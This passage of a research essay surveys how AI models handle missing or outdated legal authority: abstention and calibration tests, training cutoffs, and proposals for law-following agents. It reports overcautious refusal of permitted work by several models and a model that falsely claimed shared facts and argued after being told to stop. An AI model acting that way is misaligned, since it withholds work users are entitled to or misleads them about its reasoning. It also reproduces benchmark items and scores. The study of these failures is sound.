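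A judge should be able to change his mind on a really open question after hearing a better argument, and some of the persuasion seemed to depend on legal substance. In all eight matches in which an advocate argued against itself, the version that had seen the original arguments from the case won more often, though usually by a small margin. But the order of the arguments has no legal significance, and swapping it still changed the verdict in at least 11% of trials for every judge. The same models were much steadier without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave its usual verdict 97% of the time.

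An invented precedent could sway these judges. For most of them, arguments that opened with a precedent did better than arguments that opened with the text of a statute, though for Gemini 3 Pro and for GPT-5.1 at medium effort they did worse. Suttle and Lillis caution that a strong precedent may simply be a sign of a strong case. They do not report checking whether the precedents were real, and they did not compare real precedents with invented ones.

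The study also did not compare the models with human judges. Two law graduates who rated 180 pairs of arguments agreed on the better one only 100 times, so human judges might be swayed in different ways too. Because all 15 cases were hard, the study cannot show whether models would hold firm on settled questions, as a good judge should.

### Is the law open, or is the model unsure?

*The Order of Physical Law* (2025) distinguishes epistemological legal indeterminacy, where a correct answer exists but people don't know it, from ontological legal indeterminacy, where uncertainty remains even when all the relevant facts and law are known. An AI that lacks the 2015 dog-bite decision has epistemological uncertainty, which the decision would remove.

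Some legal philosophers deny that the ontological kind exists. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) recounts the debate between the legal realists, who argued that legal rules often fail to yield a single answer, and Ronald Dworkin, who held that even hard cases have a right answer that proper interpretation can find. An AI does not need to settle this debate, because even if Dworkin is right, competent lawyers disagree about some cases, and a person about to act needs to know that.

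An AI can't tell which kind of uncertainty it has just from the fact that its answers waver. A model may waver because the law is open, because it lacks an authority, because it reasons badly or because of technical accidents. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest, for example, that answers can vary because computers may add rounded numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

Some people use inconsistency as a sign of a borderline case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system for moderating online content in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy. This works better for a platform's policy than for law, because the model has the whole policy in front of it but may never have seen a relevant legal decision.

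*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of three small models grading educational work, suggests that a model's stated confidence is least useful where people disagree. When the human graders were unanimous (1,887 decisions), Claude Haiku was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 88% of the time. When they split (213 decisions), the figure was 62% for Claude Haiku and 51%, about chance, for Gemini Lite. Part of the drop may be because the "right" answer on those items was only the majority's view, a weakness that 2–1 court judgments share when used as an answer key.

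A more promising approach is to change the information the model has and see whether its answers stop changing. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) does something similar outside law, using 650 test cases to separate uncertainty caused by missing documents, ambiguous questions and lack of ability. For one group of cases, the researchers classed a question as ambiguous if a model failed on it but succeeded when given a clarification. In law, this would mean giving the model the current statute and later decisions. If its answers then become steady and correct, it lacked an authority. If they keep changing, the law may be open, or the model may just be bad at applying it.

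No published study appears to have asked AI systems whether legal questions are settled or open and compared their answers with the judgment of lawyers who had all the current authorities. The closest is a small part of Magesh and colleagues' test of commercial research tools, which included ten questions on points where US appeals courts disagree and ten on points that a recent appeals court ruling had changed. One question of the first kind was whether prosecutors in the Sixth Circuit must prove that a person accused of harboring undocumented immigrants acted intentionally. Such questions concern the rule in only one circuit, where the point may well be settled, so a tool could answer correctly without knowing that other courts disagree.

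## Can a model tell when it lacks the relevant authority?

A missing authority does much less harm if the model detects the gap and declines to answer. Declining for lack of evidence is called abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, also counts partial abstention, in which a model's response states that it can't answer and then offers a guess.

To abstain when it should, a model needs to be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about tenancy law with 90% confidence in each answer. It is well calibrated if about 90 of the answers are right. If only 60 are right, a landlord who acts on all of them will make 40 mistakes instead of the ten he expected.

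A model can abstain too rarely or too often. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) gives the example of a juror who knows the defendant, where the question is whether the judge must dismiss him. Under the retrieved passage, a court "may" dismiss a juror who could not be impartial. The word "may" is enough to answer that the judge has no such duty, so a model that abstains because it considers the passage insufficient is wrong. If someone removes that passage and the related ones, the model should abstain rather than give a fluent answer.

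### A test with the right holding removed

Demir measured both mistakes on ten models in October 2026. American judges often follow a citation with a short statement in brackets of what the cited case held. CaseHOLD, an existing test, hides that statement and asks a model to pick it from five options. The other four are similarly worded statements from other citations. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, chosen at random, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made the sixth option the right answer.

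In one of these, a court cites *In re Bernal* when it declines to introduce a remedy that looks fairer in hindsight. All six chatbot-style models chose a statement about remedies that a party had not pursued in time. The statement fits the passage reasonably well but comes from a different case.

The other four models are decision models, a type that the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with a model called Jev. A decision model builds on a language model but gives a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. TypeSafe trains Jev to make those probabilities match how often each answer is right.

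In the table, a wrong pick means that a model chose a holding when none was correct, and a needless refusal means that it chose "none" when the correct holding was among the options.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on the original test | Wrong picks (1,670 questions) | Needless refusals (3,644 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
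| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

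Accuracy on the original test is a poor predictor of caution. Pplx-decider and Gemini tie for the highest accuracy at about 88%, but pplx-decider picks a wrong holding about 50% more often. When no holding was correct, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4o-mini still named one about as often as random choice would (83%). They do detect some missing holdings, because they choose "none" far more often when the right holding is missing than when it is there.

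Jev makes the fewest wrong picks, partly because it refuses readily. It refused about 1,170 of the questions without a correct holding and about 950 of the others, so only 55% of its refusals were justified, compared with about 87% of Gemini's. Users can make a decision model more or less cautious by changing the probability of "none" at which it refuses. When Demir set pplx-decider to refuse needlessly as often as Gemini does, it caught 57.7% of the missing holdings, compared with Gemini's 62.2%. Gemini was therefore the best of the ten at distinguishing questions with a correct holding from those without one, although it cost about 55 times as much to run as pplx-decider.

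Training can also change how cautious a model is. Before further training, the small open model Qwen3-8B refused 58% of the questions that had a correct holding. After Demir trained it on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 questions, it behaved almost exactly like Jev, with 31.2% wrong picks and 24.6% needless refusals. Training it on the correct answers instead made it more accurate but less cautious, with 38.1% wrong picks and 7.2% needless refusals. This gives some support to Kalai and colleagues' view that developers could teach models to admit ignorance.

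### Weighing the two mistakes

Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and sending the other questions to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the correct holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The person would have to review more than 12.7% of questions, because that figure excludes the questions sent for review that had no correct holding.

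Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. Demir scores each method as

cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary checks,

where *k* is the number of unnecessary checks that do as much harm as one wrong citation. The table applies this to 100 questions. The last column is for a lawyer who ignores the models and looks everything up, which is unnecessary for the 69 questions that have a correct holding.

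| *k* | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees | Looking everything up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 22 | 69 |
| 5 | 95 | 60 | 69 |
| 10 | 187 | 107 | 69 |

If a wrong citation is five times as bad as an unnecessary check (*k* = 5), the pair of models is the best of the three. If it is ten times as bad, the lawyer does better without the models. Demir found that at *k* = 10 the best setting for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person, which is close to looking everything up. Nobody seems to have measured *k* for legal work, and it surely differs between a student's essay and an appeal.

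The same reasoning gives the minimum confidence a system should have before it answers. Suppose its answer is right with probability *p*, and that if it is wrong, no correct holding is available. The average penalty is then *k*(1 − *p*) for answering and *p* for refusing, so the system should answer only if *p* is above *k*/(*k* + 1). That is 50% for *k* = 1, 83% for *k* = 5 and 91% for *k* = 10. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces the idea of a confidence threshold for refusing to a rule that Chow proposed in 1957 for machines that recognize printed characters.

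Demir's results have several limits:

- The generative models were mostly small and cheap, and ran at their lowest reasoning setting above none. Stronger models might do much better, though Demir cites AbstentionBench, a comparison across twenty datasets in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining.
- The test was multiple choice. The option "none" reminds a model that the right answer may be missing, and chatbot users rarely give such a reminder. A chatbot can also hedge in its own words, which these models could not do.
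- The share of questions without a correct holding, 31%, was the researcher's choice. With a smaller share, refusing would be less useful.
- The only kind of gap was a holding swapped for one from another case. The questions ask what an earlier court cited a case for, so a model can score full marks with holdings that courts have since overruled.

### Models that argue when told to stop

Models often fail to abstain when simply told to. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025), cited in Demir's introduction, gave eight models a trade secrets dispute and two precedents, all described as lists of standard facts such as "the owner took security measures". The models had to argue for the plaintiff by pointing to facts that the dispute shared with a precedent, then answer for the defendant, and then reply. If there were no shared facts, they had to write a set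 phrase and stop.

In 30 of the sets, the dispute shared no facts with either precedent. GPT-4o stopped in 26 of them, Qwen's QwQ-32B in 17, Llama 4 Maverick in 15, a version of DeepSeek R1 in 7 and Llama 3 70B in one. Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o-mini never stopped. In one of its failures, the DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should first check for shared facts and stop if it found none, but then claimed that two facts appeared in both cases and argued from them.

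The task requires almost no legal knowledge because a model only has to compare short lists. Ignorance of the law therefore can't explain the failures. When the models argued anyway, they mostly used facts that came from the cases, so a check for invented facts would not have caught most of these arguments. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

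Telling a model not to guess can make it abstain more often without making its answers any better. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested models answering from memory with an instruction to state that they could not verify a citation unless they were certain of it. The small model Qwen3-14B gave misleading answers 69.9% of the time, down from 89.8% without the instruction, and abstained the other 30.1%, so none of its answers were correct. Because it knew almost none of the citations, it should have abstained almost every time.

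The instruction can also cause too many refusals. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) tested SaulLM, a model trained on legal texts, which answered 60.9% of factual questions correctly under lenient grading. When the prompt allowed it to abstain, it refused 85.6% of the questions and got 68.3% of the rest right. Its answers were only slightly more reliable, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell to 9.9%. With sample answers in the prompt, it refused only 39.8% and got 81.2% of the rest right.

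### Does a model know how old its knowledge is?

A model could at least warn that a rule may have changed since its training. To do that unaided, it needs today's date and the approximate date its training data ended.

Models tend to place their own cutoff too early. Of the 23 models with developer-declared cutoffs that Pęzik and colleagues tested, 17 gave an earlier date, six gave the declared date and none gave a later one. Several newer models answered September 2021, the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, so they may be repeating web text about that older model. The rate at which models refused questions about events after their cutoff ranged from 13% for Google's small Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

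Models also cannot reliably tell today's date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* found that, unless the prompt gives the date, instruction-trained models put the current year within one year of the end of their training data. Two years after that data ends, such a model would still treat its knowledge as nearly current. Giving the date in the system prompt changed the year the models stated in up to 94.6% of cases, but it rarely changed the tense they used. When the models completed phrases such as "In 2024 there", the year at which the more likely tense switched from past to present or future moved to the new date in only 1.7% of cases. The experiment used small open models and did not test whether this affects warnings about changes in the law.

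*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accuracy, month by month, with their own reports of what they knew. It used 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. A model picked each value from a short list and, in a separate question, stated whether it knew the value or was guessing. Chance accuracy was about 27% on a subset of facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value.

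Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it continued to claim knowledge until early 2023. GPT-5 did much better. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its declared cutoff, and it disclaimed knowledge of all 231 later facts in the subset. It also disclaimed knowledge of some earlier facts, but answered 75% of those correctly. An instruction to answer as of a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but left its accuracy almost unchanged.

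GPT-5 had a perfect record on later facts, but ChatGPT-5.1 refused none of the German questions on amended statutes. The two tests used different models and prompts, and Qian and colleagues explicitly offered "I do not know" as a choice. The difference in the questions probably matters more. A model has no inflation figure for a month after its training ended, so there is a gap it could detect, whereas for an amended statute it already has the old answer and nothing seems to be missing.

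Even a model that tracked dates perfectly would fail to notice that many rules are outdated, because legislatures changed many of them long before its training cutoff. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Meta AI and Perplexity on 60 contract-law cases. GPT-5.2 got all 20 cases on two established topics right. On the ten cases about specific relief (court orders to perform a contract) and its 2018 amendments, GPT-5.2 got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The sample is small, but the wrong answers matched the law from before the amendments. A warning that the law may have changed "since my training" would not help with an amendment from 2018.

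A model's declared cutoff is also not enough to decide when it should warn that the law may have changed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge can run a few months past its declared cutoff, and recommends the release date as a safe upper limit. That limit suits researchers who test predictions, because they need the last date on which a model could have known something. A legal user needs the earliest date from which a model might have missed a change in the law, which can be years before the declared cutoff.

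### What each warning sign misses

A system that can't reliably detect gaps in its knowledge has to rely on other signs that an answer is weak. Suppose a model learned only the old wording of section 574b, and the German tenant asks it in February 2025 whether his emailed objection counts.

The system could ask the model how confident it is. Demir tried this with GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 CaseHOLD questions. When none of the available holdings was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%. At about that level of confidence, the model should answer even if a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary check. Refusing whenever it stated less than 90% removed many of the wrong picks, but finding a threshold that works requires questions with known answers. Decision models' probabilities were much better calibrated on the same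 questions, though Demir cites a study in which Jev's confidence could stay high without any information relevant to the answer. On the tenant's question, the model would probably be very confident, since nearly everything it has read agrees.

Confidence can also mislead when a model's sources conflict. *Cherry-pick Override* points out that a model judging a claim may confidently choose one side, and a confidence threshold can't detect this. In law, the system might retrieve two conflicting appeals decisions and follow one without mentioning the other.

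Asking the same question many times works better against invented citations, because a model that has to guess a page number will probably guess differently each time. It works badly against errors the model has learned firmly. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, in substance, in all 15 further attempts. The tenant would probably be told all 15 times that he needed a signed letter. Invented holdings can be consistent too, as Liu and colleagues found when they checked the ones that had passed Dahl and colleagues' comparison of two answers.

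A second model catches errors that only the first makes. But when Gemini cited a wrong holding in Demir's test, pplx-decider chose the same wrong holding about half the time, so requiring the two to agree only halved the errors. Some wrong holdings mislead many models, as the one in the *Bernal* question misled all six generative models. Shared errors are probably a worse problem with outdated law, because models from different companies learn from much the same web pages. Two models whose training data ends in 2024 will both judge the tenant's email invalid. A newer model might disagree if its training data includes enough text about the amendment.

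The system could also search, and treat an empty result as a warning. If a search for a cited case finds nothing, the case may not exist, but if a search for later decisions that overrule it finds nothing, the case seems to be good law. Neither conclusion is safe if the collection is incomplete. If the tenant's system searches an outdated copy of the German Civil Code, the result won't be empty, so there will be no warning.

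## What should an AI check before it treats an act as lawful or unlawful?

An AI agent that searches an outdated copy of a legal code gets no warning, and it can't rely on its own confidence to detect the problem. It therefore needs to run a fixed set of checks every time. Legal scholars who want AI agents to obey the law have begun to work out what those agents would have to know.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

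O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people they serve, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. In one of their scenarios, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill a rival candidate, and the agents hack the candidate's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. *Law-Following AI* calls such agents "AI henchmen" because they obey the law only when that suits the person giving the orders.

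O'Keefe and colleagues think that agents can read the law itself, whereas much of the earlier work assumed that programmers would have to translate a few legal rules into code. An agent would need to find the laws that apply, reason about them, track changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. As evidence they cite LegalBench, a collection of legal tests from 2023, on which GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time. Models recalled the right rule only 59.2% of the time, but they note that agents can search current statutes and cases. They expect fairly reliable legal analysis by the time agents can do any computer task as well as a human expert, but don't claim that existing models are good enough.

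Those figures are old, and newer models know far more law. But the figures don't measure whether a model notices that a rule has changed, and even strong models failed to notice this in the German and Chinese tests.

Even an agent with all the relevant legal sources will meet questions the law hasn't settled. It could follow its own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, since courts have the authority to settle disputes. The prediction would have to ignore factors such as the agent's own ability to bribe a judge, hide evidence or obtain a pardon. American federal judges do something similar when state law is unsettled and they predict how the state's highest court would decide. The method helps little with rules that rarely reach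 a court, including many that bind the US executive branch.

O'Keefe and colleagues would also let agents take some legal risk, because nobody expects perfect compliance with every law. They leave ten questions to later research, including how much risk to allow and under which laws. More than forty scholars discussed this research agenda at a workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

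Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could maintain regularly updated collections of law for each jurisdiction, which an agent would query when it acts. To establish the jurisdiction, the agent could use location data, information about the user, or a contract that names the governing law. The researchers also want tests of whether systems choose the right jurisdiction. They add that most existing tests measure how well AI performs legal tasks, and few measure whether an agent obeys the law while doing something else.

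Knowing the law may not be enough to make an AI follow it. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason why training an agent to obey the law should be easier than training it to have good values. An agent that cares only about the letter of the law may also look for loopholes. Similarly, an agent doing legal research could stop at the first favorable case to finish its task sooner.

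### An experiment with citation rules

Dahl and Martínez (2026), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, doubt that current models can reliably follow legal rules. They tested models on the *Bluebook*, a manual of more than 500 pages that prescribes how American lawyers cite sources. They think a model that could internalize and apply legal rules should do well on this test, because the *Bluebook*'s rules are public, detailed and mostly mechanical.

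A typical question describes a 2005 US Supreme Court case, "Susette Kelo, et al., Petitioners v. City of New London, et al.", and gives the volume and page. The right answer is "*Kelo v. City of New London*, 545 U.S. 469 (2005)". Of the 2,058 questions, 914 ask for a whole citation and the rest ask for a missing part of one. Dahl and Martínez took them from two textbooks and from footnotes in the *Harvard Law Review*. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the key exactly, including italics and small capitals, apart from trivial differences such as stray spaces.

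On average, six models from 2026 got the whole citation right 42.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did best with 51.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst with 22.7%. Dahl and Martínez then tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning switched on and, separately, with reasoning off and the relevant *Bluebook* rules in the prompt.

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Citations for court documents | Citations for law reviews | Average |
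|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 66.3% | 18.1% | 42.2% |
| With reasoning | 69.7% | 25.3% | 47.5% |
| With the rules in the prompt | 79.2% | 47.1% | 63.1% |

They also entered OpenAI models in the citation exams that five law reviews use to choose student editors, using o3 for four of the exams and GPT-5 for the other. At four of the five schools, the model scored below every student who won a place.

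Dahl and Martínez infer from this that law-following AI is a distant prospect. They argue that if models can't follow rules this clear, they are unlikely to follow law that people dispute and that keeps changing. They don't think good bar exam results prove otherwise, because those results come mainly from multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to recognize the right answer.

### How far the result carries over

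Obeying the law often leaves more room for error than citing a case, because many different acts are lawful and an agent can choose one well within the limits. A German tenant who isn't sure whether an email is enough can send a signed letter as well. A citation test has no such safe option, because only one exact string of characters is correct and a missing italic counts as much as the wrong court.

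With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Sol got 25.3% of the law review citations right, and 64.5% when Dahl and Martínez ignored typeface. They rightly take the second figure as proof that many errors are substantive, but most of the errors when typeface counted were in typeface alone.

Some of the substantive errors would matter to a judgment of lawfulness. In one answer, a model left out "on other grounds" when it wrote that a higher court had reversed a Florida decision. A reader would conclude that the higher court had reversed the decision on the point for which the author cited it. When asked to fill in only this kind of later history, the models were right 40.4% of the time. Dahl and Martínez say that errors this serious are rare overall.

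The weak results in the experiment are hard to dismiss as a problem of old technology, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did poorly. Newer models might still do better, since OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger ones since then, and only GPT-5.6 Sol was also tested with reasoning. The Thai court cases come closer to testing whether AI can judge if an act is lawful. In those cases, commercial models mostly reached the court's verdict when they were given the right sections of the law.

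GPT-5.6 Sol got more than a third of the citations wrong even with the rules in its prompt, which is the most useful result for anyone building an agent. The finding should apply better to the many exact rules in statutes, such as those on deadlines, forms and amounts, than to a standard such as hardship.

Dahl and Martínez found a partial remedy. A model sorted the information in each question into labelled fields, such as the parties and the year, and an ordinary program then applied the citation rules. Average accuracy rose from 42.6% to 75.0%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 85.5%. This method requires some of the hand-coding that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. The code can also go out of date. A program written in 2024 to check the form of tenants' objections would have rejected every objection sent by email in 2025. Dahl and Martínez don't expect the method to work for every legal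 task.

### Five checks

O'Keefe and colleagues list finding the law and tracking changes among an agent's tasks without prescribing a routine. The errors that researchers have measured suggest one:

1. Fix the date and place of the act, and look for transitional rules. In the Chinese test, models applied new statutes to old events, and chatbots may guess the place from the language of the question.
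2. Retrieve the text in force on that date. ChatGPT-5.1 rarely applied the right version from memory in the German test.
3. Open each authority and confirm that it supports the point. Looking up whether it exists catches too little, because most of the bad citations in the Colombian test were to real provisions.
4. Check what later courts and legislatures have done, in more than one source. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments in Hellyer's sample.
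5. Report what the checks could not establish. Most of the reviewing models in the internet standards experiment caught far more outdated citations once a warning told them that their record had gaps. "Two citators show no overruling as of today" gives the reader such a warning, and "still good law" doesn't.

The first check matters most, because an agent that has the wrong date or country will apply the other four to the wrong law, however well it does them. None of the checks relies on the model's confidence.

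A written record of the checks also helps people tell whether an agent made a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable reading of the law or merely produced an excuse, a problem that O'Keefe and colleagues raise. The record would show whether the agent had looked for legal authorities that contradicted its position.

### One agent's decision

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes a startup founder who hands market research, product design and investor materials to a team of AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. The research agent starts copying material from websites, and Kolt asks whether it has complied with the sites' terms of service.

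Suppose the agent wants to copy prices from a competitor's public website, whose terms forbid automated copying. It remembers that the highest court of a hypothetical state held that such terms don't bind visitors who never accepted them. In the first check, the agent finds that the terms name that state's law and that the relevant date is today. In the second, it finds no statute on the point. In the third, it opens the decision and finds that the visitor read the pages by hand, so the holding supports automated copying less firmly than the agent remembered. In the fourth, it finds no later decision or statute that changes the rule, though there is one later decision citing the ruling that it could not open. The agent reports this gap and says that it found no case on automated copying.

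Whether these checks are worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, the rule has a 90% chance of still being valid, and the act has a 95% chance of being lawful if the rule is valid and a 30% chance if it isn't, which makes 88.5% overall. Suppose the checks cost $2, a wrong refusal costs the founder $200 in time spent copying prices by hand, and unlawful copying costs $2,000, including the harm to the competitor. Without checking, copying from memory costs 0.115 × $2,000 = $230 on average and refusing costs 0.885 × $200 = $177, so the agent should refuse.

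If it checks first, it copies when the rule stands and refuses when the rule has changed. The average cost is

0.9 × 0.05 × $2,000 + 0.1 × 0.3 × $200 + $2 = $98.

All of these amounts are made up, but the pattern in the table is more general.

| Cost of an unlawful act | Act from memory | Refuse from memory | Check, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5.75 | $177 | $7.75 |
| $2,000 | $230 | $177 | $98 |
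| $20,000 | $2,300 | $177 | $179 |

The checks are worth doing only in the middle row, where they can change the decision. At $50 the agent should go ahead whatever it finds. At $20,000 it should refuse even if the rule still stands, because a 5% chance of acting unlawfully is too expensive. Searching for more amendments won't help there. The agent needs a lawyer's opinion on automated copying, or it could ask the competitor for permission or, as Kolt suggests, buy the data under a contract.

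The example also assumes that the checks detect every change in the law. If they miss a third of them, as the citators did, the average cost in the middle row rises from $98 to about $143. That is still better than refusing, but the saving shrinks by more than half.

A calculation like this is suitable only when there is doubt about what the law is. An agent that knows an act is unlawful and does it anyway because the calculation favors it is what O'Keefe and colleagues call a henchman. Some possible crimes are also too serious to be given a figure in the table.

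### Would such an agent be usable?

An agent may take thousands of steps in a day, and it would hardly get anything done if it researched the law before each one. O'Keefe and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that an agent that had to consult a human lawyer on every legal question would be far less efficient, which would make their proposal much less attractive. They also expect some customers to prefer an agent that cuts corners.

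Most steps an AI takes need no legal research, because tasks like sorting a spreadsheet or booking a meeting room rarely raise a legal question. A model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to which steps do need it, so a developer could list the kinds of act that always trigger the checks, such as ending a contract, publishing personal data or copying other people's material.

One set of checks can also cover many acts. If the research agent copies 5,000 pages from the competitor's site, checking the law for each page would cost $10,000, while checking it once would cost $2. For other sites under the same state's law, the agent would mainly have to read each site's terms. It can store the answer with its date and reuse it the next week.

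Stored answers become outdated too, though slowly. At the rate of change in the Thai civil code, an answer that depends on five provisions has about a 0.5% chance of being out of date after a month. The agent could cut that risk by dropping a stored answer whenever an official register announces an amendment to one of its provisions. Many agents could share the same store, but then a single mistake would mislead all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly worry that one judge's error could change the behavior of every agent if they all immediately adopted each new ruling, so they suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges should hear such disputes first.

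An agent can also become useless by refusing too much. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, which refused 85% to 99% of the requests it should have refused but complied with only 71% to 85% of the acceptable ones. An agent that refused whenever it couldn't verify a point would comply with far fewer acceptable requests, since no citator is complete. Under the fifth check, the agent instead reports the gap, and the person in charge can often decide whether it matters.

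These measures answer the objection for routine work in a few jurisdictions. They help much less when an agent does something different in a different country every hour, because it can rarely reuse an earlier answer. Nobody seems to have measured how much checks like these slow an agent down or how often they lead it to refuse lawful requests.

### What developers tell their models

Developers already instruct their models to obey the law. The 12 February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, contained the rule "Comply with applicable laws". According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the rule forbids models from producing illegal content or taking illegal actions themselves. Under the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude was to prefer the response least associated with planning or engaging in illegal activity.

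Anthropic has since replaced that text with a constitution dated 21 January 2026. Kolt and colleagues note that the original drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and that the revised version no longer incorporates such legal texts. The new version is meant to give more guidance on what Claude should do when its values conflict. OpenAI handles conflicts with a ranking of rules that it calls the "chain of command".

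O'Keefe and colleagues consider it unclear how well deployed models follow these instructions, or whether they actively reason about their legal obligations. The wording they quote from the Model Spec and the 2023 constitution doesn't explain how a model should find out which laws apply or whether they have changed. An agent that manages flats and learned only the old section 574b could follow either instruction and still tell a tenant in February 2025 that his email didn't count.
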